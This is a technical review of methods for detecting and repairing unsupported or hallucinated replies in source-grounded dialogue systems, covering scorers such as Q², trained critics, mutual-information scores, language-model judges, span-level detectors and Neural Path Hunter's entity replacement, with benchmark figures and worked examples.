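*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a scorer designed specifically for grounded dialogue. It generates questions from the response and checks whether the answers found in the source match those in the response. In one example, the source describes coffee as "slightly acidic" and stimulating to humans, but the reply is "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans."

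1. Q² picks out the names and noun phrases in the reply, including "coffee".
2. A question generator writes a question that this phrase answers: "What is very acidic?"
3. A question-answering model answers it from the reply. If the answer isn't "coffee", Q² discards the question. To leave out opinions, it also discards questions with "I" or "you" as the subject and questions that contain "my" or "your".
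4. The same model tries to answer the question from the source. It finds no answer, because the source doesn't describe anything as very acidic.
5. Q² compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1 and a missing answer scores 0. For anything else, an entailment model compares the answers, with the question placed before each. Support scores 1 and contradiction scores 0. If the model finds neither, the score is the word overlap between the answers.
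6. The reply's score is the average over all its questions.

The question "What is very acidic?" scores 0. If Q² also generated "What does it have stimulating effects on?", for which the answer is "humans" in both texts, that question would score 1 and the whole reply would score 0.5.

The entailment model in step 5 handles differences in wording. If the reply says a band formed in "LA" and the source says "Los Angeles", the answers share no words but mean the same thing.

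Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on 600 replies from two Wizard of Wikipedia systems, half of them unfaithful. At an arbitrary cut-off of 0.5, Q² flagged 86.7% of the unfaithful replies and 32.1% of the faithful ones. Its accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 65.3% for an entailment model applied to the whole reply.

Q² was much better at ranking systems. Its average score almost perfectly ranked simulated systems with 5% to 25% unfaithful replies, with a correlation of 0.98. Mistakes on individual replies largely cancel out in an average, so a scorer can be good enough to compare two systems but too noisy to choose which replies to rewrite.

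Small talk causes some of those mistakes. For the reply "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue", Q² generated the question "What is purple?" The reply's answer, "my favorite color", differed from the source's, which lowered the score of a faithful reply. In a random sample, about 20% of replies produced no usable questions. For such replies, Q² uses the entailment model's label for the whole reply, and gives a score of 0.5 if that label is neutral.

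Q² also ignores the dialogue history. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the user asks for the genre of *Home Alone* and the system replies "it is a comedy". Q² generated the question "What is it called?", got "a comedy" from the reply and "home alone" from the source, and marked the faithful reply as unfaithful.

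### Trained critics

Dziri and colleagues used their FaithDial edits to train a critic, which takes a source and a reply and labels the reply faithful or hallucinated. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on about 34,000 labelled replies. The 14,000 unfaithful replies were originals from Wizard of Wikipedia, and FaithDial workers had edited most of the 20,000 faithful ones.

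The paper's abstract reports a gain of 12.8 F1 points on BEGIN. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. The reported gain matches the gap between this critic and one trained on DECODE, a dataset about contradictions within conversations (71.6 versus 58.8), but the results table labels both scores as accuracy. The gain over a model trained on MNLI, a standard general-purpose entailment dataset, is 10.5 points.

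Dziri and colleagues then used the critic to measure how often T5, another language model from 2019, hallucinated after training on different datasets. They also had people judge 200 replies from each setup, which gives a direct check on the critic.

| T5 trained on | Tested on | Hallucinated, according to the critic (%) | Hallucinated, according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | FaithDial | 46.5 | 55.8 |
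| FaithDial | FaithDial | 4.3 | 23.2 |
| FaithDial | CMU-DoG | 21.8 | 48.4 |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 95.5 | 68.4 |
| FaithDial | TopicalChat | 59.3 | 41.0 |
| TopicalChat | TopicalChat | 95.0 | 71.4 |

The critic is much too lenient in the second row, where nearly a quarter of the replies were hallucinated but it flagged only about one in 23. A likely reason is that it learned the editors' style along with faithfulness. Most of its faithful examples came from those editors and all its unfaithful examples came from the original crowdworkers, so it may judge a reply faithful because it sounds like FaithDial.

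The choice of scorer also changes how much FaithDial seems to help. On the FaithDial test set, training T5 on FaithDial instead of Wizard of Wikipedia cut hallucination by 42.2 points as measured by the critic and 32.6 points as judged by people, but raised the Q² score by only 4.3 points.

### Mutual information

Nandwani and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful reply should be much easier to predict with the source than without it. Their score is the pointwise mutual information between the reply $\hat{u}$ and the source $k$, given the dialogue history $c$:

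$$\text{PMI}(\hat{u};k\mid c)=\log\frac{p(\hat{u}\mid k,c)}{p(\hat{u}\mid c)}$$

The score comes from running an ordinary language model over the reply twice, once with the source and history and once with the history alone, and subtracting the second log-probability from the first. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the score is a sum with one term per token. If a source passage about the Forth Bridge raises the probability of "1890" from 0.002 to 0.6, that token adds $\log 300\approx 5.7$. A date that isn't in the passage adds about zero or a negative amount.

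The method needs no training. A model with 560 million parameters is enough, and using models of up to 7 billion changed the F1 score by no more than 0.02. Because the score has no fixed range, it was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the cut-off was chosen on a separate part of BEGIN, as was done for the other scorers.

Their results on BEGIN allow a direct comparison. They report precision and recall for *faithful* replies. The table below converts these figures into the shares of faithful and unfaithful replies that a scorer would flag. The last column applies those shares to a system with a 4% base rate, at which the hypothetical detector had a precision of 25%.

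| Scorer | Unfaithful replies flagged | Faithful replies flagged | Precision at a 4% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 84% | 18% | 16% |
| Q² | 79% | 26% | 11% |
| FaithDial critic | 93% | 51% | 7% |

These precision figures are rough, because BEGIN's replies come from old models and the evaluation counts generic replies as unfaithful. But when so few replies are unfaithful, a system that relied on any of these scorers would mostly rewrite good replies.

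Part of the advantage of mutual information comes from the dialogue history. Without the history, the F1 score for recognizing faithful replies falls from 0.697 to 0.643.

The method can give a good score to a reply the source doesn't support, because it measures only whether the source influenced the reply. For example, a passage that mentions Ringo Starr and *Pokémon* separately also makes a reply that Starr created *Pokémon* more likely. The score still tracks human judgment to some extent. When Nandwani and colleagues used it to steer a system's choice of words, the share of replies that people rated faithful rose from 52% to 60% on one dataset and from 69% to 80% on another. The steered systems had trouble with greetings and goodbyes, which no document makes more likely.

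### HALT-RAG: combining weak signals

Goswami and Kurra (2025), in *HALT-RAG*, return to entailment models but add other evidence. They cut the source and the reply into windows of 320 tokens and run two ready-made entailment models on the pairs, without changing the models' parameters. The highest and average probabilities across the windows become features, along with the lengths of the two texts, the ratio of those lengths, and two measures of word overlap.

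For dialogue, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted to a number between 0 and 1) estimates the probability that the reply is hallucinated, so a higher score is worse. A final step calibrates the probabilities, so that about 70% of the replies with a score of 0.7 are hallucinated. The average gap between the predicted probability and the actual rate was 0.013. Calibration makes it much easier to choose a sensible cut-off, and none of the scorers above is calibrated.

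Good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection. On HaluEval, a benchmark that includes deliberately generated hallucinations, the F1 score was 0.979 for question answering, 0.776 for summaries and 0.739 for dialogue. Goswami and Kurra attribute this to the windows, which can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, but they didn't test longer ones. They also tested only on HaluEval, where the sources are clean and relevant, whereas real searches often return noisy and irrelevant passages.

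### Language models as judges

The most common approach now is to give a large language model the source, the conversation and the reply, and ask whether the reply is faithful to the source. The model needs no training for this task and can work out what pronouns such as "it" refer to in the reply.

The clearest recent test of this in conversation is *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Its conversations run four to eight turns and were generated from Korean financial documents. Some were then edited slightly to plant errors, such as a changed number or a misused financial term. In others, a refusal replaces a good answer, or the answer stays but the relevant passage is removed from the sources. Half of the 808 test samples are faithful. The middle columns below show the share of each kind of sample that a judge flagged. The figures for faithful replies are calculated from the published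 precision and recall.

| Judge | Hallucinated replies flagged | Faithful replies flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 11% | 0.860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 8% | 0.849 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 11% | 0.823 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 35% | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 6% | 0.732 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 88% | 0.674 |

The best judges are about as good as the hypothetical detector. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably do better.

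F1 is a poor basis for choosing a judge. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B have nearly the same F1, but GPT-4o wrongly flags over five times as many faithful replies. If 4% of replies were unfaithful, about 8% of the replies GPT-4o flagged would be unfaithful, compared with 28% for Qwen3-32B. Llama's F1 of 0.674 is barely above the 0.667 that a judge would get here by flagging everything.

Cho and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,624 examples made with the same method from other institutions' documents. The task was harder because the judge had to separate faithful answers, hallucinations, justified refusals and unjustified refusals. With all refusals scored as one group, accuracy rose from 0.688 to 0.896, higher than GPT-5's 0.855. When the model wasn't trained to explain whether the question was answerable before giving a verdict, it reached 0.822. The planted errors in the training and test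 data came from a similar process, which probably helped the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

Most judges, including all the GPT and Gemini models, were least accurate on refusals. Even the fine-tuned model classified only 75% of them correctly, and GPT-4o classified 37.5% correctly. The Gemini and GPT models usually identified unjustified refusals, but they also tended to mark justified ones as faults. A repair system with such a judge would rewrite "I don't know" when it is the best available answer.

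Errors about whether to answer matter more in practice than the benchmark's mix of errors suggests. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered the questions from the 404 faithful samples, 282 of their 808 replies were wrong. Of those, 247 were errors about whether to answer. Only 3.5% of GPT-4o's replies and 5.2% of Gemini's had wrong, unsupported or irrelevant content. In a field test of a deployed financial chatbot, Cho and colleagues estimate that about 22% of replies were hallucinated. Of the 224 cases that experts confirmed, 65 were answers to questions that the documents couldn't answer.

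Results on DiaHalu, a 2024 benchmark, are much worse. In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026) used its task-oriented part, 210 conversations about tasks such as restaurant bookings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best judge on K-FinHallu, got an F1 score of only 0.535. Its recall was 97% and its precision 37%. These figures imply that it flagged 198 of the 210 conversations, when about 75 contained hallucinations.

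The paper's own method, TeQHallu, has the language model turn the reference text into a database, query the database about each claim, and then re-evaluate its first verdict. This reduced the number of flagged conversations to 73, of which 43 were flagged correctly, and raised F1 to 0.581. With GPT-4, F1 was 0.582. The method takes five calls to the model instead of one and about five times as much input text.

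DiaHalu tests more than faithfulness, because it also counts incoherent and irrelevant replies as errors. It has no separate source, so TeQHallu built the database from the conversation itself. But direct judging had a similar problem on RAGTruth, a set of single answers and summaries with supplied sources, where Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average recall of 95% and a precision of 48%.

The same judge model can flag too much on one test and too little on another. Llama 3.3 70B had higher recall than precision on K-FinHallu (86% and 67%) but lower recall than precision on RAGTruth (55% and 78%). The tests differed in their prompts, languages and kinds of error, so developers need to measure a judge's behavior in their own system.

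### Detectors in a new domain

The same problem is usually worse for trained detectors, because they learn features of one dataset that don't apply to others. When Nandwani and colleagues split the BEGIN results by dataset, the FaithDial critic's F1 score for recognizing faithful replies was 0.794 on Wizard of Wikipedia, the source of its training data, but 0.156 on CMU-DoG and 0.039 on TopicalChat. Those two datasets are harder for every scorer, but the F1 score for mutual information only fell from 0.771 to 0.663 and 0.584, respectively.

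Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, using detectors that rely on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They trained each detector on one of six datasets, covering trivia, common sense, reading, conversation and mathematics, and tested it on the other five. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random hallucinated answer gets a worse score than a random correct one. Three standard trained detectors averaged between 0.52 and 0.58 outside their own domain, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

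Their alternative, SpikeScore, relies on the observation that a model is more likely to contradict itself later if its first answer was false. After the first answer, they prompt the model with follow-up questions until the conversation has 20 turns. One of the standard trained detectors then gives each answer a hallucination score $S_k$, where $k$ here is the number of the turn. SpikeScore is the sharpest jump in the sequence:

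$$\max_k\,|S_{k+1}-2S_k+S_{k-1}|$$

Consecutive scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 give 1.4, whereas a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 gives 0. A detector that is unreliable on a new kind of question can still show an abrupt change.

SpikeScore averaged 0.75 to 0.79 across four models, and Deng and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. In their experiments, correct answers had an average SpikeScore of $\mu$ with a standard deviation of at most $0.2\mu$, and hallucinated answers averaged more than $2\mu$ with a standard deviation of at most $0.5\mu$. The difference between the scores of a random hallucinated answer and a random correct one then has a mean above $\mu$ and a variance of at most $0.25\mu^2+0.04\mu^2=0.29\mu^2$. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far below its mean, the hallucinated answer scores higher with probability at least $1/(1+0.29)\approx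 0.775$.

This isn't a guarantee for new domains, since it assumes that the measured averages and spreads will hold there.

The advantage also held when the models answered from retrieved passages. With detectors trained on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts, SpikeScore reached 0.76 to 0.87 on two retrieval tests, while the detector it builds on reached 0.59 to 0.64 by itself. But SpikeScore needs 19 extra replies for every response it checks, which makes it impractical for a live assistant. It also needs access to the model's activations, so it can't be used with a closed model through an online service. Most of the tests measured whether answers were correct, not whether a source supported them.

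### High scores for the wrong reason

A response can get a high faithfulness score because the source supports it, or because it contains nothing the scorer can mark as unsupported. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) report an extreme case. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions using passages from five search methods, then scored the answers with a popular evaluation tool. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 across the five methods, but rose to 0.978 when they supplied no passages.

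The tool looks for claims that contradict the source, so it finds none when the source is empty. If it had required the source to support each claim, as the paper's definition of faithfulness does, any factual answer without a source would have failed. The answers without passages were poor, averaging 0.287 for relevance to the question, compared with 0.658 to 0.701 for answers with passages. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, which makes all these scores a little less reliable.

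In a live system, a failed search can leave the source empty. A contradiction-based score would then be near its maximum even though the reply has no evidence behind it, so no reasonable threshold would send the reply for repair. The system should check for an empty source separately, and its scorer should look for support as well as contradiction. Support seems the more useful signal in general. In Goswami and Kurra's tests on summaries, removing the entailment probabilities lowered F1 by 4.5 points, compared with 2.1 points for the contradiction probabilities.

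Generic replies benefit from the same loophole. "What an interesting bridge!" contradicts nothing, so a scorer that only counts contradictions gives it full marks.

Scorers that look for support would tend to make the opposite error and send small talk and honest refusals for rewriting, as the word-overlap metrics on BEGIN would. The mutual information of a generic reply is close to zero because the source hardly changes the reply's probability, and Q² often can't generate any questions from such a reply. BEGIN's separate label for generic replies avoids both errors if the detector can recognize those replies, and a separate relevance score helps show which of them are failures.

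In one of Nandwani and colleagues' test conversations, a driver back from active military duty asks about a lapse in car insurance. The document explains the exemption and lists the papers to bring, but the system replies that it found no relevant information, a stock answer that appears about 1,800 times in its training data. A score based on contradictions could easily pass that reply, even though it leaves the driver without the answer.

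## Finding the unsupported words or claims inside a response

A whole-response score can trigger a repair, but it doesn't show what to repair. Suppose a user asks about the Forth Bridge and the system replies: "It's a cantilever railway bridge that Fowler and Baker designed. It opened in 1890, and they also designed Tower Bridge." The example passage supports three of these four claims and doesn't mention Tower Bridge. A rewriter given only the score could easily remove the correct date and keep the claim about Tower Bridge.

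The unsupported part of a response is usually small. In RAGTruth, the median hallucinated span is five tokens long, according to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026). Huang and Lane (2026) report in *SHAM-Bench* that RAGTruth's question-answering replies average about 131 words, of which 7 are hallucinated. A detector that marks the exact words lets an editor keep the rest of the response.

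### Neural Path Hunter's critic

The critic in Neural Path Hunter reads the dialogue history, the knowledge-graph triples and the reply, then labels each word of the reply as hallucinated or not. No existing dataset had such labels, so Dziri and colleagues created one by damaging the human replies in OpenDialKG in two ways:

- For 60% of the damaged replies, they replaced each name with another of the same type, such as a person with a person. The new name couldn't appear in the local graph or the conversation. This imitates extrinsic hallucination.
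- For the other 40%, they swapped the subject and object, so "Crescendo was written by Becca Fitzpatrick" became "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". This imitates intrinsic hallucination.

Since they had altered the replies themselves, they knew which words were wrong and didn't need annotators to label the training data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the altered and original replies. To test it, they had people mark the hallucinated spans in 500 replies that GPT-2 had generated with greedy search.

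| Critic's training errors | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object only | 44.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
| Replaced names only | 68.7 | 46.9 | 55.8 |
| Both, in a 60/40 mix | 83.05 | 61.02 | 70.35 |

The mixed critic is clearly the best, but it still misses almost 40% of the hallucinated material. One likely reason is that the swapped sentences are too easy. Many are implausible, such as one in which a book writes a person, so the critic can spot them without using the graph. Real intrinsic errors are more plausible, and some join the right names with the wrong verb, which neither kind of damage imitates.

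The critic rarely flags a faithful reply. Annotators checked 200 flagged replies from each of three dialogue systems and found a hallucination in 95.5% to 97.5% of them.

The repair also depends on which words the critic flags. When Dziri and colleagues replaced every name instead of only the flagged ones, the replies scored worse than with no repair on FeQA, a faithfulness measure that compares answers to questions much as Q² does. GPT-2's replies scored 26.5 before repair, 29.0 after repair of the flagged names, and 18.2 after replacement of all names. The other two systems showed the same pattern.

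### Word-level detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors mark any unsupported span, including numbers and descriptions. The usual measure is span F1, which Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, compute from character positions. If $S^*$ is the set of positions that annotators marked as hallucinated and $\hat{S}$ is the set that the detector marked, then

$$P=\frac{|\hat{S}\cap S^*|}{|\hat{S}|},\qquad R=\frac{|\hat{S}\cap S^*|}{|S^*|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

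This measure is harsh on short errors. If the annotators marked "1950" and the detector marked "in 1950", recall is 100% but precision is 4/7, so F1 is only 0.73, even though an editor would easily find the error from that flag.

The table shows results on RAGTruth. SOPO is a 4-billion-parameter model trained with hints from a larger model, and LettuceDetect is a small open-source classifier that labels each token. The other two are general-purpose models from 2025 that were given a prompt.

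| Detector | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Span F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO, 4B version | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| o3 | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5 | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |

Finding the unsupported words in a response is much harder than detecting that the response contains some. When Dong and colleagues scored detection on whole responses rather than words, SOPO got 84.8% and LettuceDetect 79.2%. GPT-5 found more of the hallucinated text than the other systems, but annotators had accepted over two-thirds of the text it flagged, so rewriting everything it flagged would mostly change good text.

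The trained detectors lose much of their advantage on unfamiliar material. Huang and Lane combined six datasets covering tasks such as question answering, biographies and translation. LettuceDetect scored a span F1 of 0.833 on RAGTruth's questions, which resemble its training data, but 0.198 on biographies. GPT-5-mini, with only a prompt, scored between 0.402 and 0.603 on all six tasks.

These scores aren't comparable with those of Dong and colleagues, who report 0.644 for LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's questions. The two papers probably average differently. Most answers to those questions contain no hallucination, and counting each correctly unflagged answer as a perfect score would raise the average.

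None of the six tasks is dialogue, and older evidence suggests that performance would be worse on dialogue. *DialFact* (2021), a fact-checking benchmark built from Wizard of Wikipedia, found that models trained on other kinds of text did poorly on conversation.

More varied training data may help. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) updates Neural Path Hunter's approach of damaging correct text. A language model proposes a small, plausible error in a correct answer. A program then makes the edit and records its exact position. The program rejects an edit if it changes too much of the answer or if a name it invents already occurs in the source. About half of the attempted edits to code passed these checks.

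The resulting detector, with 2 billion parameters, got a span F1 of 0.689 across code, tool output and documents. On code alone it got 0.60, while two much larger models using only a prompt got at most 0.22. The training and test errors came from the same process, though, which favors the trained detector.

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind mutual information to single tokens. A supported token should depend more on the source than a hallucinated one does. But a correct token can be predictable from the words just before it. After "John Fowler and Benjamin", for example, a model may not need the passage to predict "Baker". CORTEX therefore also counts the source's indirect influence on a token through earlier tokens.

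It then smooths the labels, because hallucinated tokens come in runs. In RAGTruth, a token is hallucinated 90% of the time when the previous token is, compared with 0.6% when the previous token is supported.

Word-level detection is fast enough for live use. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes such a detector for vLLM, open-source software that runs language models. In its example, a database gives the Eiffel Tower's dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 meters, but the reply gives 1950 and 500 meters. The detector should flag those two figures but not "Paris, France".

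By itself, this detector has an F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. An entailment model then compares each flagged span with the source and cancels the flag if the source supports the span. This removes false alarms but can't catch hallucinations the detector missed. The whole check typically adds 76 milliseconds.

### Splitting a reply into claims

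Whether a word is correct can depend on what a pronoun elsewhere in the reply refers to. One way to deal with this is to rewrite the reply as atomic claims, each of which makes sense by itself. VISTA, which Lewis and colleagues developed, does this in four steps, with a language model for the first three:

1. Decomposition: the model lists every claim in the reply, using the earlier conversation to replace pronouns with names. It must also list claims that the reply takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" contains the claim that embroidery is a needlework technique.
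2. Verification: the model checks each claim against the source and the claims stored from earlier turns, then marks it verified or unverifiable.
3. Classification: the model gives a reason for each unverifiable claim, from the four classes below.
4. Storage: VISTA stores the verified and out-of-scope claims for use in later turns and leaves out the rest.

The four classes of unverifiable claim are:

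- Out of scope: opinions and personal experiences, such as "The assistant thinks the Forth Bridge is beautiful".
- Contradicted: "The Forth Bridge is a suspension bridge".
- Lacking evidence: "Fowler and Baker designed Tower Bridge".
- Abstention: "The assistant doesn't know the ticket price".

A repair system could rewrite claims that are contradicted or lack evidence, and leave opinions and honest refusals alone. The failed claims can also guide the rewrite. Fine-Refine, for example, gives them to a language model as feedback.

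The Forth Bridge reply splits like this:

| Words in the reply | Atomic claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "It's a cantilever railway bridge" | The Forth Bridge is a cantilever railway bridge. | Verified |
| "that Fowler and Baker designed" | Fowler and Baker designed the Forth Bridge. | Verified |
| "It opened in 1890" | The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. | Verified |
| "they also designed Tower Bridge" | Fowler and Baker designed Tower Bridge. | Lacking evidence |

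The reply never names the Forth Bridge, so without the user's question, the model might write the third claim as "It opened in 1890". A strict checker can't verify this because the claim doesn't specify what "it" is. Worse, if the passage also said that the Forth Road Bridge opened in 1964, the model might guess wrong and write "The Forth Road Bridge opened in 1890". The checker would mark this as contradicted, and the repair step could then replace a correct date with a wrong one.

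Lewis and colleagues found a real case of this in FaithDial. In a conversation about the Chainsmokers, the reply says that "the EDM-pop duo" had its breakthrough with a 2014 song. The source confirms this, but the original label marks the reply as unsupported, probably because the reply doesn't name the duo. The claim is easy to verify with the earlier turns.

### VISTA's results

Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with FActScore, an older method that also splits text into claims but ignores the conversation, and with a language model that judges the whole reply at once. They ran all three methods with eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5, on four benchmarks: 500 labeled replies each from AIS and BEGIN, 2,229 from FaithDial, and 639 from FADE, which has GPT-2 replies based on OpenDialKG. The table shows each method's accuracy at separating supported replies from the rest, averaged over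 the eight models.

| Benchmark | VISTA (%) | VISTA, lowest to highest (%) | FActScore (%) | Whole-reply judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 61.8 | 58.6–64.4 | 55.6 | 52.9 |
| BEGIN | 79.9 | 72.0–87.2 | 60.8 | 65.7 |
| FaithDial | 75.2 | 65.2–81.7 | 58.5 | 55.1 |
| FADE | 64.5 | 62.4–66.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |

VISTA beat FActScore in all 32 comparisons and the whole-reply judge in 30. Both exceptions used Llama 3.1 70B, one on BEGIN (77.4% against 79.0%) and one on FaithDial (72.4% against 72.9%), and neither difference is statistically significant. Several of VISTA's smaller leads, especially on AIS and FADE, aren't significant either.

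The comparison favors VISTA a little, because its prompts include worked examples and the whole-reply judge's prompt doesn't. Lewis and colleagues removed parts of VISTA to see which ones mattered, using DeepSeek-V3 on FaithDial:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full VISTA | 81.70 |
| Without stored claims from earlier turns | 81.74 |
| Without dialogue history when splitting the reply | 77.24 |
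| Without worked examples in the prompts | 70.17 |

The whole-reply judge got 55.5% with the same model, so the examples could account for up to 11.5 points of VISTA's 26-point lead. The history added 4.5 points, and the stored claims made no difference here.

The benchmarks' labels also limit these scores. When annotators relabeled 227 turns, their new labels agreed with the old ones on only 73.6% of them. VISTA with GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3 was 92.5% accurate against the new labels. However, a detector that flagged every turn would have been 83.3% accurate, because that share of the turns contained something unverifiable.

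The results for individual claims are more useful for repair. The 227 turns contained 888 claims, or 3.9 per turn. People found 213 claims that lacked evidence and only 8 that the source contradicted, even though the researchers had included extra conversations that were likely to contain contradictions.

GPT-5 marked 41 of those 221 faulty claims as verified. It also marked 31 of the 418 supported claims as contradicted or lacking evidence, a false alarm rate of 7.4%. If these mistakes were independent, about 26% of replies with four supported claims would have at least one false alarm. Mistakes probably cluster, so the real share should be lower.

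Llama 3.1 70B had the opposite problem. It wrongly flagged only 16 supported claims but accepted 105 of the 221 faulty ones.

Checking claims one at a time can also hide contradictions between turns. If a speaker says their brother lives out of town and later says he lives in the city, the two claims, read separately, could be about two brothers. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 500 conversations, half of which contained a reply that contradicted an earlier turn. VISTA with GPT-5 caught 15.2% of the contradictions, and 86.4% when the full conversation was added to the verification and classification prompts. GPT-5 did slightly better without splitting replies into claims (86.8%, with fewer false alarms), but the four weaker models were more accurate with splitting.

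Splitting a response into claims can lose a refusal. In a separate test, VISTA recognized 231 of 250 refusals. In 7 of the 19 it missed, the list of claims left out the refusal. For example, one reply declined to reveal other people's passwords, but the list kept only its general remarks about privacy. A repair system might then try to fix those remarks because they lack evidence.

VISTA is also slow. Checking every system turn in one FaithDial conversation takes between 10 seconds and 3 minutes, depending on the model.

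### Finding the first faulty turn

Sometimes the mistake started in an earlier turn. Fan and colleagues found that some wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. Repairing only the latest reply leaves the original error in the conversation history, which the model uses to generate its next reply.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) test whether models can trace an error to its origin. They used records of AI agents, which work through a task in steps and call tools such as databases. They planted an error in one turn of each record, then adjusted the later turns to fit. In one example, a database returns 5 as an author's ID number, but the agent reports 8. Any later step that uses 8 is wrong only because of that mistake. A detector must decide whether the record contains a hallucination and, if so, name the earliest faulty turn. It gets no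 credit for naming a later error that followed from it.

In English, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both detected whether a record contained an error with about 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Among the faulty records each model detected, Gemini identified the turn containing the error 76.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 73.3%. In Chinese, Gemini had the highest detection accuracy, 64.6%, and identified the correct turn 54.9% of the time. Most other models' detection accuracy was close to chance.

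The score for naming the turn excludes every faulty record that the model failed to flag, so it overstates how often a model would find the origin of an error. On the other hand, some planted errors weren't valid. People who checked samples of 100 records accepted 92.2% of the planted errors in English and 84.1% in Chinese, which may explain part of the gap between the languages. These records also differ considerably from conversations about a Wikipedia passage, which usually have fewer steps to trace.

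Qiu and colleagues give the detector the complete record, but a live system has only the turns so far. *DialFork* (2026) includes a test with this restriction, for conversations that are supposed to follow a set procedure. The detector receives one turn at a time and must decide after each whether the conversation has departed from the procedure. Its score depends on how many turns separate its answer from the turn where the departure began.

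The user has usually seen an old error by the time the system finds it, but the system can still correct it openly or stop relying on it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) presents Loci, a method that ranks the pieces of information a system has picked up during a conversation by how likely each is to be wrong. In simulated conversations with the most errors, Loci ranked an invalid piece first in 74.4% of failed cases, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. Depending on its confidence, Loci then keeps, removes or verifies the suspect information, since removing something correct would also harm the conversation.

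## Repair with a trained model

Neural Path Hunter (2021) and REM (2023) established two approaches to repairing unfaithful replies in grounded dialogue. Neural Path Hunter replaces only the names its critic has flagged, while REM rewrites the whole reply. Both use small language models fine-tuned for the task. Most newer systems prompt a large model instead, but their designers still have to choose between changing a few words and rewriting the whole reply.

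### How Neural Path Hunter replaces a name

Suppose a user asks what the Forth Bridge crosses, and the system replies, "It crosses the River Tay in Scotland." The nearby part of the knowledge graph has these facts:

- (Forth Bridge, crosses, Firth of Forth)
- (Forth Bridge, located in, Scotland)
- (Forth Bridge, designed by, John Fowler)

The repair has four steps:

1. Masking: the critic flags "River Tay", and the system replaces it with a blank. The rest of the reply stays as it is.
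2. Building a query: a language model processes the conversation and the reply with its blank, and produces a vector (a list of numbers) that represents what belongs there. After "it crosses the", this query should resemble the vectors for bodies of water.
3. Scoring the graph: every name and relation in the nearby graph also has a vector. The retriever puts the query in the object's place in each fact, as in (Forth Bridge, crosses, ?), and scores how well the three vectors fit together.
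4. Insertion: the name from the best-scoring fact fills the blank, which gives "It crosses the Firth of Forth in Scotland."

For the scoring, Dziri and colleagues use a standard function called DistMult. If $h$, $r$ and $q$ are the vectors for the subject, the relation and the query, the raw score is

$$\sum_d h_d\, r_d\, q_d$$

where $d$ runs over the positions in the vectors. The score is high when the three vectors have large values in the same positions.

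To train the retriever, they hide names in human replies and have it recover them. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}$$

The first part is the usual language-model loss, which falls as the model gives the human reply a higher probability. The second part is contrastive, meaning that it compares the right answer with wrong ones, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $s^+$ is the (positive) score for the correct name and $s^-_j$ are the scores for some wrong names, then

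$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}=-\log s^+ +\log\Big(s^+ +\sum_j s^-_j\Big)$$

If the correct name scores 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.3 and 0.1, this loss is $-\log(0.6/1.0)\approx 0.51$. Cutting both wrong scores to 0.05 lowers the loss to about 0.15, although the correct name's score hasn't changed. The retriever therefore has to learn to separate the correct name from the wrong ones, not just give it a high score. The wrong names come from the surrounding graph or from other examples in the same training batch. Those from the graph are harder to rule out because they're related to the topic.

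(The published formula has a minus sign before the second logarithm. That would reward high scores for wrong names, so it's presumably a misprint.)

### What the replacements achieved

Dziri and colleagues repaired replies from three systems: GPT-2 with the graph facts added to its input; AdapterBot, which adds small trained modules to a fixed language model; and GPT2-KE, which stores the graph in its parameters through fine-tuning. The table shows their scores on FeQA, the question-answering measure of faithfulness.

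| System | FeQA before repair | FeQA after repair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.54 | 28.98 | 2.44 |
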